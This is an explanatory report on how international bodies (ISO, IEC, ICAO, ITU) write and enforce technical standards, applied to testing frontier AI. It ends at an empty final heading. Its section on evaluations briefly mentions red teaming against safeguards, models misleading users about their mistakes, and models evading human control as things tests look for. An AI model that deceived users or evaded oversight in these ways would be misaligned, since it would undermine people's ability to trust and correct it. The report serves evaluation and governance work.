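# International bodies and the technical standards for testing frontier AI systems

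## What a technical standard is and what is tested in a frontier AI system

A technical standard is a written, agreed specification of how to make, do or measure something. For example, standards define the size of A4 paper and the format of international telephone numbers. Several governments and companies now want standards for testing frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models, so that a result from a laboratory in London would mean the same in Washington or Beijing. Some of them want a new international body to write the test methods. Proposals for AI often take as a model the older bodies that have set standards for aircraft and telephone networks for decades, mostly without the power to compel anyone to follow them.

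### Standards, laws, principles and company policies

The usual formal definition of a standard comes from a joint guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the largest standards bodies. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, gives the definition as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The last phrase excludes a specification that a customer writes for a single order.

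That definition leaves open whether anyone has to obey the document. Trade negotiators defined the word more narrowly because a product requirement can shut out foreign goods as effectively as a tariff. In an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, they reserved "standard" for documents "with which compliance is not mandatory" and used "technical regulation" for binding product rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, uses "standard" differently. Its member states must either apply its "Standards" or formally declare a difference from them. Who has to follow a standard therefore depends on the rules of the body that wrote it and on what national lawmakers have done with it since.

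A law is binding because someone with legal authority made it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) points out that voluntary standards can also become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. A principle only states an aim. For example, the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, but two laboratories could both endorse that aim and test the same model in entirely different ways. A company policy, such as a developer's commitment to test each model before release, can be as detailed as any standard, but it binds only the company, which can rewrite it.

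### Products, management and test methods

Some standards describe a product. A sheet of A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres, and anyone with a ruler can check it.

Other standards describe how an organisation runs itself. The best-known example, ISO 9001, covers quality management. A firm that follows it keeps records, audits its own procedures and corrects its mistakes. A factory with well-controlled procedures can meet ISO 9001 and still make a mediocre product.

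A test-method standard describes how to measure something. For example, to find a sunscreen's sun protection factor under the ISO method, technicians spread 2 milligrams on each square centimetre of a volunteer's skin, shine an ultraviolet lamp on it, and compare the dose that reddens protected skin with the dose that reddens bare skin. A thinner layer would give a lower number, so the figure on the bottle is meaningful only because laboratories agree on how much sunscreen to apply. Regulators and buyers, not the standard, decide how high the factor should be.

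Fort uses a longer classification, taken from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, which also covers terminology and the interfaces between devices. She then merges measurement standards with product-performance standards, arguing that the two largely overlap for frontier AI. They do overlap, but keeping them separate makes it clear that governments that disagree about how much risk to accept could still agree on how to measure it, with each setting its own limit on a shared scale. In 2024 Fort found that standards bodies had put most of their AI effort into terminology and had recently begun to turn to management processes, but that measurement and testing still needed more work.

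### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Showing that a particular product meets a standard requires conformity assessment, which Electropedia defines as the demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes three common forms. Testing determines a characteristic of an object, as a blood test does. Inspection is a regular check against set criteria, such as those for a fire extinguisher. In certification, an independent body gives written assurance that the object meets the requirements. ISO itself issues no certificates, although the phrase "ISO certified" suggests that it does. The US government's trade guide, *WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, adds a cheaper option, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker declares that its own product meets the requirements.

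This shifts the need for trust from the manufacturer to the laboratory or certifier. Accreditation meets that need by having an authoritative body examine the laboratory and attest that it is competent. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* guidance calls this "checking the checkers". In the United Kingdom, a single non-profit organisation, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), accredits laboratories and certifiers in every sector. The standard it applies to testing laboratories sets technical requirements and also requires the laboratory's management to meet the principles of ISO 9001 (UKAS, 2022). The European Union's legal definition, which European Accreditation reproduces, ties accreditation to "a specific conformity assessment activity", so a laboratory's accreditation for drinking water does not cover asbestos.

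UKAS is also subject to checks. According to the Department for Business and Trade, the law requires the government to monitor the national accreditation body at regular intervals and the body to undergo regular evaluation by its peers. Internationally, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over this work on 1 January 2026 from two older associations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other against a common standard, with no higher inspector above them, and those that pass join an arrangement under which members recognise results from each other's countries.

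An accreditation body can judge whether a laboratory carries out an AI test method competently only if somebody has written the method down. Without a written method, it can look at record-keeping, staff and impartiality, but it has little basis for saying that the laboratory's results about a model are right. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reported early AI standards from ISO and IEC "but little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification".

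### Three kinds of standards body

A standards body is any organisation that writes technical standards. The main difference among such bodies is who belongs to them.

Governments belong to treaty organisations such as ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which are both United Nations agencies. The ITU describes itself as the only UN agency open to private-sector members. Companies and universities join the technical discussions in its study groups, but only states may vote on certain matters, according to CADE's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide from a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The ITU's texts differ greatly in legal force. Its Radio Regulations, which coordinate the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, are a treaty, as the ITU notes. It gives its technical standards, called Recommendations, "non-mandatory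 status until they are adopted in national laws". One Recommendation, E.164, sets out the plan for international telephone numbers. Compliance with it is voluntary, yet CADE's *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services* calls it the basis on which public telephone networks work together worldwide.

National standards institutes belong to federations, the largest of which are ISO and the IEC. These federations are private organisations, although some of their member institutes are government bodies. The IEC specialises in electrical and electronic technology. Besides full members, it has affiliates, mostly newly industrialised and developing countries, which can adopt its standards nationally, according to IEC's *Participation and engagement*. ISO and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which Fort judged in 2024 to be the most active and established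 international forum for AI standards.

Industry and professional groups are made up of companies and individual engineers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes standards, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AI benchmarks. Such groups can draw directly on the people who build the technology, but their membership may be unbalanced. Fort does not count the IEEE as truly international because its participants are disproportionately based in the United States.

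| Body | Members | Voting on standards | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 193 states | Two-thirds of the Council, a smaller group of elected states | States must apply a Standard or notify a difference; Recommended Practices are only desirable |
| ITU | 194 states, plus more than 1,000 companies and other organisations | States alone vote on certain matters; other members share in the technical work | Recommendations are optional unless national law adopts them |
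| ISO | One national standards institute per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| IEC | 89 member countries and 78 affiliates in 2025 | Same rule as ISO | Same as ISO |

Under the voting rule in the last two rows, which comes from the procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), a draft can win two-thirds of the committee's votes and still fail. Suppose 30 participating members of a committee vote on a draft, 21 for and 9 against. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement with 70 per cent, but fails because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. If ten institutes from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 22.5 per cent and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Each country has one vote, whether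 or not it has an AI industry.

Before a committee draft goes out to the national bodies for the main vote, the committee's chair normally has to find consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair must hear sustained opposition and try to resolve it, but such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". ISO could therefore publish a standard that the United States or China had opposed in committee, but it could not make either of them use it. Trade law does impose a limited duty. The *WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* guide explains that a WTO member writing a binding product regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's legitimate aim.

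The procedure also takes time. By default, the vote on a proposal lasts 12 weeks, the comment period on a committee draft 8, the main vote 12 and the final vote 6. These periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time experts spend writing and revising. Committees can shorten or skip some steps, but Fort still regards slowness as a particular problem for AI, especially because committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

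### Frontier systems and the tests for them

Frontier AI has no single agreed definition. Fort adopts one from earlier work by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who define it as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that "could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This definition reflects why governments care about frontier AI, but it is awkward for testing because an evaluator may have to test a model to learn whether it belongs in the category. Defining the category by relative capability avoids this problem. A frontier AI system is then a general-purpose AI model, together with the tools it has, at or near the highest capability that any such model has reached. The drawback is that the category changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

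A model that can only answer in text may fail at tasks it can do when given a web browser, a program for running code and several attempts. A test result therefore applies to a particular system under particular conditions and is not a fixed property of the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards prevent it from doing certain things. Capability tests examine, for example, whether a system can find an exploitable flaw in software. Tests of tendencies examine whether it misleads users about its own mistakes, and safeguard tests examine whether a developer's filters block requests for help with a chemical weapon.

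Evaluators have four main ways of looking for answers:

- An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program puts to the system and usually marks without human help.
- In an expert attack on safeguards, often called red teaming, specialists try to make the system do what its developer built it to refuse.
- An agent task gives the system a goal, a set of tools and a limit on time or cost, and the evaluator scores what it has accomplished by the end.
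- A study of help given to human users, or uplift study, compares how well people carry out a task with the AI system and without it.

Benchmark results are easier for another laboratory to reproduce than the results of expert attacks. A second laboratory can rerun a benchmark with the same questions and settings, but the outcome of an expert attack depends heavily on who the experts are and how long they keep trying.

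### The case for common methods

Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for international agreement on standards. First, people can use AI products across borders, and misuse or accidents can also cause harm across borders, so a state may be unable to manage the risks through its own regulation alone. Second, inconsistent national rules could slow the spread of useful systems, because developers may decline to export to countries whose rules do not fit. Among other institutions, they sketch an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, and they name ICAO as one precedent. They also point to the difficulty of keeping standards up to date with a fast-changing technology and of giving states a reason to take part.

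A new organisation is one of several options in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. Others include adapting existing bodies such as ICAO and the ITU, and letting the domestic rules of key countries spill over into the rest of the world. Fort's ratings show a trade-off in choosing members. A group of like-minded governments rates high on speed of response and expertise but low on legitimacy, while a globally inclusive forum rates high on legitimacy but low on the other two. A group built around the United States and China falls between them on speed and legitimacy, and rates high on expertise.

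It is unclear whether bodies without coercive power, or a few states acting together, can set the methods everyone uses to test frontier AI systems.

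## How ICAO's aviation standards enter national law

ICAO adopts standards for licensing pilots, and national authorities issue licences to those standards. As a result, a pilot with a licence from one member state can usually fly that state's aircraft into any other. ICAO itself issues no pilot licences and cannot change any country's law, and the first article of its founding treaty recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its own airspace.

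The treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. It applies only to civil aircraft, not to military, customs or police aircraft.

### Rules that take effect unless states object

A treaty normally binds a state only to text it has ratified, but the Chicago Convention has a quicker route for technical rules. In Article 37, each state agrees to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation regulations. To that end, ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices on subjects such as airports, air traffic control, airworthiness and crew licensing. Under Article 54, ICAO's Council does this work and publishes the results as Annexes to the Convention.

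Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council (27 of 40 states) must vote for the text, which ICAO then sends to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council so decides, unless a majority of all member states (97 of 193) register their disapproval before then. No parliament has to ratify the text. Lawyers often call this tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent.

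Article 38 lets a single state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within sixty days of adoption in the case of an amendment. The Council then informs all the other states, and the standard stays in force for them.

Amending the Convention itself takes much longer than adopting a new standard, because two-thirds of the member states have to ratify the change. According to ICAO, a new standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. In October 2016 governments signed an amendment to enlarge the Council, but it came into force only on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, as ICAO announced that month.

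Article 12 requires each state to keep its own rules of flight as close as possible to ICAO's, but over the high seas ICAO's rules apply directly and no state can opt out individually. A Council vote on how aircraft fly and manoeuvre there comes close to legislation, and only a majority of the member states could block it.

### Standards and Recommended Practices

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs). ICAO's *Annex 1 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), which covers personnel licensing, defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international air navigation and to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a Recommended Practice is only "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. In the English text, Standards use "shall" and Recommended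 Practices use "should".

States must notify ICAO when they depart from a Standard. ICAO invites them, but does not require them, to report departures from a Recommended Practice when the information is important for safety.

ICAO's rules on a single subject can include both Standards and recommendations. For example, a Standard requires pilots and controllers to reach at least Level 4 ("operational") on a six-level scale of proficiency in the language they speak over the radio. Anyone below Level 6 must also retake the test periodically, but the interval is only a recommendation. ICAO's *Personnel Licensing FAQ* gives it as three years at Level 4 and six years at Level 5. A state that retested its Level 4 pilots every four years would not be following the recommendation, but it would have no duty to tell anyone.

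### One Standard, from an accident to a licence

ICAO's language rule began with an accident that killed 349 people. In response, the Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, decided in September 1998 to address language proficiency. Poor English had also contributed to earlier fatal accidents, according to *Language Proficiency Requirements* (2007), a paper the Council presented to a later Assembly.

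Specialists from governments and industry usually draft the standards in panels and working groups, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Proficiency Requirements in Common English Study Group did this work for this rule. The Council adopted the group's recommendations, according to *ICAO New Language Requirements Implementation* (2007), a bulletin from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

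The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, sits between the specialists and the Council. States nominate its members, and the Council appoints them for their expertise in aeronautics. The 2026 changes increase its membership from 19 to 21. The Commission reviews a draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, revises it and passes it to the Council with an assessment of its impact, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. This consultation is probably a state's best chance to influence a rule, because its objections can still change the wording. After the Council votes, a state can only comply, notify ICAO of a difference or hope that a majority of other states will join it in disapproving.

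The Council adopted the language amendment to Annex 1 on 5 March 2003. The amendment covers whatever language pilots and controllers use on the radio, though people often describe it as an English requirement. A pilot on an international flight must be proficient in either English or the language of the ground station. A controller serving international routes must be proficient in English and any other language the station uses.

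The amendment applied in stages:

- From 27 November 2003, air traffic controllers had to demonstrate their ability by whatever means their national authority chose.
- From 5 March 2004, the same applied to anyone seeking a new pilot's licence.
- From 5 March 2008, pilots with older licences had to demonstrate it too, and both pilots and controllers had to do so on ICAO's scale, at Level 4 or above.

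The dates for pilots follow from Article 42 of the Convention, which can protect people who already hold licences from a new Standard for up to five years after its adoption.

A new ICAO Standard changes little until a state puts it into its own regulations. For example, national authorities issue pilot licences under national regulations. ICAO issues none, although pilots often speak of an "ICAO licence". In 1948 the ICAO Council asked states to copy the precise wording of Standards into their regulations as far as practicable, and ICAO drafts the Annexes with that in mind.

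US regulations already required pilots to read, speak, write and understand English, but pilots' certificates did not include a statement that they could. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2008), began adding one to new certificates on 11 February 2008 and offered existing holders a replacement for two dollars. Not everyone could get one in the three weeks before ICAO's deadline, so the United States used Article 38 to notify ICAO of a difference, which moved its own compliance date to 5 March 2009.

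### What happened to the late states

Other states had to set up language training, find or write tests and examine thousands of people. When ICAO asked in November 2005 how the work was going, only 36 states replied, many of them English-speaking, and ICAO judged the result inconclusive. A second survey drew fuller answers from 59 states by April 2007, and a few more replied late. Of the states that answered the question on airline and commercial pilots, 48 expected all these pilots to reach Level 4 and 18 expected only partial success. States that were far behind had little reason to answer, so overall progress was probably worse than the answers suggested.

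At the 2007 Assembly, some states and organisations asked for a later deadline, and others wanted ICAO to enforce "a method of accountability" for non-compliance. The final resolution included neither, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), a non-profit aviation safety group. The Assembly kept the deadline of 5 March 2008 but softened the consequences of missing it.

Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention, if a pilot falls short of a Standard, the licence must list the shortfall, and the pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each state entered. The Assembly urged states to waive this requirement for up to three years if the pilot's home state had published a plan for meeting the Standard. The formal deadline was still 2008, but states with a plan effectively had until March 2011.

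Many states missed that date as well. In 2010 the Assembly adopted another resolution, *Proficiency in the English language used for radiotelephony communications*, which urged states to take "a flexible approach" after March 2011 towards those still making progress. By January 2013, 81 states had declared that they complied and 23 had supplied neither a declaration nor a plan, according to ICAO's *Implementation Status of English Language Proficiency Requirements* (2013). ICAO separately measured effective implementation at 67.75 per cent, based on audit questions about the language rules. ICAO's staff had checked that the plans were complete but lacked the resources to check their accuracy.

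The Assembly dropped the flexibility clause in 2013, ten years after the Council's vote. ICAO's Secretary General, Benjamin (2014), wrote in *Assembly Resolution A38-8* that states could stop sending in plans and that ICAO would rely on audits to follow their progress.

Neither the 2007 proposal nor the 2010 resolution contained a penalty for lateness. The Convention did provide a sanction, the loss of automatic recognition for a state's pilots, but the Assembly asked its members not to use it, probably because so many states were late. The sanction can put pressure on a single state, but applying it to dozens would have disrupted everyone's air traffic.

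The sanction was even weaker for air traffic controllers, who do not cross borders and so never need a foreign state's permission to work. Other states could have applied pressure only by keeping their own aircraft out of the controllers' airspace, and the Assembly urged states not to do that either.

The Standard set the level that pilots must reach but did not prescribe a single test for it. In 2007 the Council considered a universal test desirable but inappropriate, and backed common criteria for tests instead. ICAO began assessing tests against its criteria in 2011, but two years later it still described language testing as "largely unregulated", with great variation in methods and outcomes. Two states could therefore both report that their pilots had reached Level 4 without having measured the same ability.

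### A state that neither complies nor notifies

ICAO Standards are commonly called binding, which is more accurate for the duty to notify ICAO of departures than for the duty to conform. Article 38 of the Convention allows no exceptions to the duty to notify. But a state may depart from a Standard whenever it finds compliance impracticable or deems a different rule necessary, and the state itself makes that judgement. Annex 1 has a narrower test, in which notification follows from "impossibility of compliance". The Convention's wording should prevail, because states ratified it, whereas the Council wrote the Annex.

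The hard case is a state that neither follows a Standard nor gives notice that it differs. By September 2007, six states had notified differences from the new language requirements. But ICAO had audited 54 states in the preceding three years and found 20 that did not require their personnel to demonstrate proficiency in the language used on the radio. Even if all six notifying states were among those 20, at least 14 had neither the rule nor a notice on record, though ICAO noted that some might have made progress since their audits.

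A state that departs from a Standard without notifying ICAO has plainly broken Article 38, but it is less clear that it has also broken the Standard. One argument is that the Convention lets states depart from a Standard only by notifying ICAO, so a state that has not done so must still conform. Other states, having heard nothing, will also assume that it conforms. The counter-argument starts from Article 37, in which states promise only to collaborate towards as much uniformity as is practicable. On this view, a state may differ because it has itself found compliance impracticable, and it notifies ICAO only to report that finding. A state that failed to notify would then have broken only Article 38.

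The first argument is more convincing because, under the second, a state that conceals a difference is as free to depart from the Standard as one that discloses it. Still, the text allows both.

ICAO's remedies are limited. The Council must report infractions to the member states, and also to the Assembly if the offending state does not act within a reasonable time. Another state can bring a dispute to the Council, whose decision can be appealed to arbitrators or an international court. The strongest measures come at the end of that process, when states must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. ICAO cannot fine a government or write the missing rule into its law.

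The remedies also depend on someone noticing the problem. A state that hides a difference from ICAO is unlikely to list it on its pilots' licences, so foreign authorities may admit crews they would otherwise have questioned. ICAO audits governments' oversight of aviation, not the airlines themselves, and these audits can reveal hidden differences. A Standard is formally binding unless a state gives notice, but a state can go years without either complying or giving notice, at least until an auditor or another government starts asking questions.

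### Why states adopt the rules anyway

With such weak enforcement, states need other reasons to comply, and the most direct is recognition by other states. Under Article 33, every member state must accept the licences and airworthiness certificates issued by an aircraft's home state, as long as that state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A licence that does not meet the minimum is valid only in the airspace of the state that issued it, unless another state agrees to accept it.

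Suppose Kenya licenses a pilot to ICAO's Standards. She can fly a Kenyan aircraft to Paris, and France has to recognise her licence. If Kenya dropped one of the requirements, France could turn her away, and Kenyan airlines would lose business. But if she wanted to fly an aircraft registered in France, France could set its own conditions, such as further training or another exam.

Shared airspace also gives states a reason to follow ICAO's standards. Foreign aircraft have to follow local rules, so each national difference is something visiting crews must learn and may get wrong. The state's own crews face the same problem abroad. ICAO's 2007 paper on the language rule called harm to safety the most serious consequence of non-compliance, and mentioned the recognition of licences only afterwards.

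Writing a separate national code would also be expensive. A small aviation authority could hardly reproduce thousands of technical provisions developed through expert groups and international consultation. ICAO publishes Annex 1 in six languages, in a form legislators can adopt with few changes. States were using common texts even before they had to. Negotiators at the 1944 Chicago conference drafted twelve technical annexes to guide practice until the Convention came into force, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*.

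Copying a rule is much easier than carrying it out, however. The language Standard was short, but it required teachers, examiners and tests that many countries did not have. This lack of capacity probably caused most of the delay, since the states that asked for more time mainly cited practical difficulties rather than objections to the rule.

### Who sits on the Council

Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, but the Council adopts the Standards, and the Convention favours important aviation powers in Council elections. The Assembly normally elects the Council every three years, and Article 50 requires it to give adequate representation to three groups. It first elects states "of chief importance in air transport", then those that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and finally states that ensure every major region is represented.

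In September 2025, the first group consisted of Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the United States, Canada, Brazil, China, Japan and Australia (ICAO, 2025). The same ten states made up the group after the previous election (ICAO, 2022). The other two groups had 12 and 14 members, bringing the total to 36.

The amendment that came into force in June 2026 added four seats to ICAO's Council. On 20 November the Assembly elected Ethiopia (133 votes), Türkiye (133), Oman (125) and Indonesia (110) to fill them, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The Council's 40 members will serve until the next election in 2028.

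The Convention reserves Council seats for a category of states, not for particular states, and no state has a permanent seat or a veto. Russia, for instance, is not among the current members listed in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026).

The ten states of chief importance make up about 5 per cent of ICAO's membership but hold a quarter of the Council's votes. They still need 17 more votes to adopt a Standard and four more to block one, up from three before the enlargement. They probably have further influence during drafting, because a country with a large aviation industry has more specialists to send to expert groups.

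The 153 states outside the Council can comment on drafts, and each can notify ICAO of differences between its national rules and an adopted Standard. Blocking a Standard requires 97 states to object, usually within three months.

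## How the ITU's optional recommendations gain force, and its standards for testing AI models

The ITU does not ask states to notify other governments when they ignore one of its Recommendations, as they must when they depart from an ICAO Standard. Telephone and internet companies follow many Recommendations anyway. Since 2025 the ITU has also published Recommendations for testing AI models, so formally it already does part of what some governments want a new body to do.

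### A treaty for radio, optional standards for equipment

Governments made the Radio Regulations a treaty because a transmitter in one country can drown out a neighbour's broadcasts. The Regulations divide the radio spectrum into bands, allocate each band to uses such as television or air navigation, and set out how governments register the frequencies and orbits of their satellites. Member states revise them at a conference every three or four years. A state can enter a reservation against a change, but its silence eventually counts as consent, much as it does at ICAO.

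The ITU cannot fine a government that breaks the Radio Regulations or switch off its transmitters. Governments mostly comply because they need to protect their own signals from interference. Once a government has registered a satellite's frequencies, later operators have to avoid interfering with them. A government that ignored other states' registrations could hardly expect those states to respect its own.

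An ITU Recommendation does not bind any state, even those whose experts wrote it. A government can adopt all of it, adopt part of it or ignore it.

### How a Recommendation passes

ITU members propose new standards in study groups, each covering a technical field. A group that accepts a proposal registers it as a work item and names editors to write the text. The standards for AI models come from Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, content delivery and cable television. ITU sent Circular 24 (2025), a letter about two of the group's drafts, to the governments of member states and copied member companies, associates of the study group and academic members.

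Most technical drafts take a quick route. The study group gives its "consent" at a meeting, and the ITU then invites comments for four weeks. If nobody raises a substantive objection, the text passes without another meeting. The benchmark standard F.748.44 took this route. Outsiders had little chance to comment because the ITU had restricted access to the draft.

The ITU takes longer to approve texts with policy or regulatory implications. It formally consults every member state, and the study group can approve the draft only if no state delegation at the meeting opposes it. In April 2025, Circular 24 opened such a consultation on two drafts about generative AI, with a decision due that October. One became the ITU's *Technical requirements and assessment methods of generative artificial intelligence enabled multimedia applications* (2025), or F.748.57.

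| Recommendation | Subject | Approval began | Approved or in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | Benchmark for foundation models | 24 January 2025 | 16 March 2025 | 51 days |
| F.748.77 | General framework for assessing foundation models | 17 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 | 58 days |
| F.748.57 | Generative AI in multimedia applications (slower route) | 15 April 2025 | October 2025 | About six months |
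| F.748.74 | Evaluation of multimodal foundation models | October 2025 | June 2026 | About eight months |

The last row shows that the quick route can take about eight months. The study group put forward the ITU's *Requirements and framework for evaluation of multimodal foundation models* (2025) for consent in October 2025, and the ITU dates the finished version to June 2026. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text.

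Drafting takes longer than approval. The study group registered F.748.44 in June 2024 and finished it in about 39 weeks, roughly as long as ISO's default voting and comment periods alone. F.748.77 took nearly 28 months from registration to approval. Even so, the ITU can issue many AI standards. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* lists five other AI Recommendations from March 2025 in the same series as F.748.44, on subjects including code generation, AI agents and the detection of drivers' behaviour.

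The members treated F.748.44, a benchmark for AI models, as a technical matter without policy implications when they sent it through the faster approval process. That choice is defensible for a test of reading comprehension, but it would be much harder to defend for a test used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### Three routes from optional to expected

The strongest pressure to follow a Recommendation comes from the need for equipment to work with other equipment. One example is H.264, a video compression standard that the ITU wrote with ISO and the IEC. No treaty requires phone makers to support it, but a phone without it could not play a large share of the world's video. Similarly, a country that invented its own format for international telephone numbers would cut itself off from incoming calls.

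This pressure is almost absent for AI tests. A model that has never taken an ITU test answers questions just as well as one that has, and two models can exchange text even if their developers tested them by incompatible methods. A test standard therefore has to gain force in weaker ways.

One of these is state purchasing. If a ministry requires bidders for a contract to meet a particular Recommendation, it becomes compulsory for anyone who wants the contract, though no law has changed. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told a UN summit in July 2026 that companies that follow international standards in general gain credibility and access to markets and become "more bankable" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Tech Policy Press).

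ITU Recommendations can also gain force in countries that have no standards institute of their own, or only a small one. Writing a test method for AI takes specialists whom a small telecoms regulator does not employ. Most ITU Recommendations are free, while ISO and the IEC usually charge for their standards, and a Recommendation also has the standing of a UN agency behind it. A regulator under pressure to do something about AI might reasonably copy one. How often regulators do so is the central question in a long argument about China.

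### Chinese drafts and foreign policy

The Financial Times reported in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (2019) that companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. It added that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Many people have since combined these statements to claim that Chinese firms write surveillance policy for other countries through the ITU.

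Chinese institutions advertise their role in drafting ITU standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, announced that its laboratories had led the writing of two ITU standards on the durability of batteries and mobile devices. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American chipmaker Broadcom who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained at the July 2026 summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. According to Stokel-Walker, he said of the Chinese, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves."

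The role of these standards in policy is mostly conjecture. In 2019 the facial-recognition texts were still proposals, so no country could yet have adopted them. The statement about developing countries was a generalisation about ITU standards, with no example of a government that had turned one of these texts into law. Good evidence would be a statute or public tender that cites the Recommendation, preferably with some sign that the government would otherwise have chosen different requirements.

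That last condition matters because there is a simpler explanation. Governments buy Chinese cameras because they are cheap or come with a loan, and the cameras follow Chinese specifications whether or not the ITU has endorsed them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a similar point about AI in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warning that the rapid spread of cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, risks entrenching Chinese standards.

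Wong and Fedasiuk nevertheless want the United States to take part in UN bodies. They expect the spread of Chinese rules to make exporting easier for Chinese developers and more costly for American ones. They concede that China's engagement may have been mostly for show, but think Beijing would gain diplomatically even then. Their case for American participation therefore doesn't depend on the facial-recognition story being true.

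### What the two AI standards measure

F.748.44 and F.748.77 both concern foundation models, a category that includes every frontier system. F.748.44 is a benchmark standard. The contents list of ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) has headings for six qualities of a model:

- understanding
- generation
- reasoning
- knowledge
- reliability
- robustness

Other headings cover test datasets, testing tools, and automated and manual evaluation. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, an overview of the study group's work, the datasets include multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. A program can mark the multiple-choice answers, while answers to the subjective questions usually need a human judge.

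F.748.77 is more general. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* summarises its steps. The evaluator first works out what the assessment is for, then prepares a testing environment and datasets, tests the model, analyses the results and, if appropriate, publishes them. The standard lists six criteria: functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and applicability to real uses. Testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models.

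Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions about loans. Under F.748.77, it would list the languages and types of question the model must handle, assemble test questions, run candidate models under the same conditions and compare the results. It might draw on F.748.44 for ways to test understanding and reasoning. This fits the ITU's stated purpose for F.748.44, which is to help industry analyse and improve models and help users build and select products.

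Neither standard appears to test for dangerous capabilities. F.748.44's contents list has no heading on whether a model can find exploitable software flaws, help someone make a biological weapon or evade human control. F.748.77 covers security, which CADE describes as resistance to errors and hostile inputs, and safe operation in practical use. A model could do very well on these criteria and still give expert help to an attacker. High scores for knowledge and reasoning may even be a reason for a safety evaluator to examine the model more closely.

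An evaluator could still follow F.748.77's steps to test for such capabilities, since the steps (decide what to assess, prepare, test, analyse) describe nearly any competent test. But they are so general that each laboratory is left to choose its own questions and tools, which limits the standard's usefulness for frontier AI.

The related standards also focus on performance. F.748.74 includes metrics such as word error rate, which counts the mistakes in a speech transcript, and BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. Another ITU project covers how fast a language-model service produces text.

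The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a workshop on AI testing where one group listed misuse, cyber and biological risks among its priorities and gaps. The group also called for more dialogue on security testing for frontier models and suggested holding early discussions on ITU platforms such as focus groups, which do preparatory work for later standards. But the two focus groups the ITU launched in July 2026 cover other subjects. One deals with robots and similar "embodied" AI, and the other with ways to verify the identity of AI agents.

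ITU's *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) describes a project that may be more relevant. In this notice, the cybersecurity study group tells other standards bodies about planned guidelines for a "security benchmark for foundation models". It is unclear from the title whether "security" means protecting a model from attackers, protecting the world from the model, or both.

### Who wrote them, and who uses them

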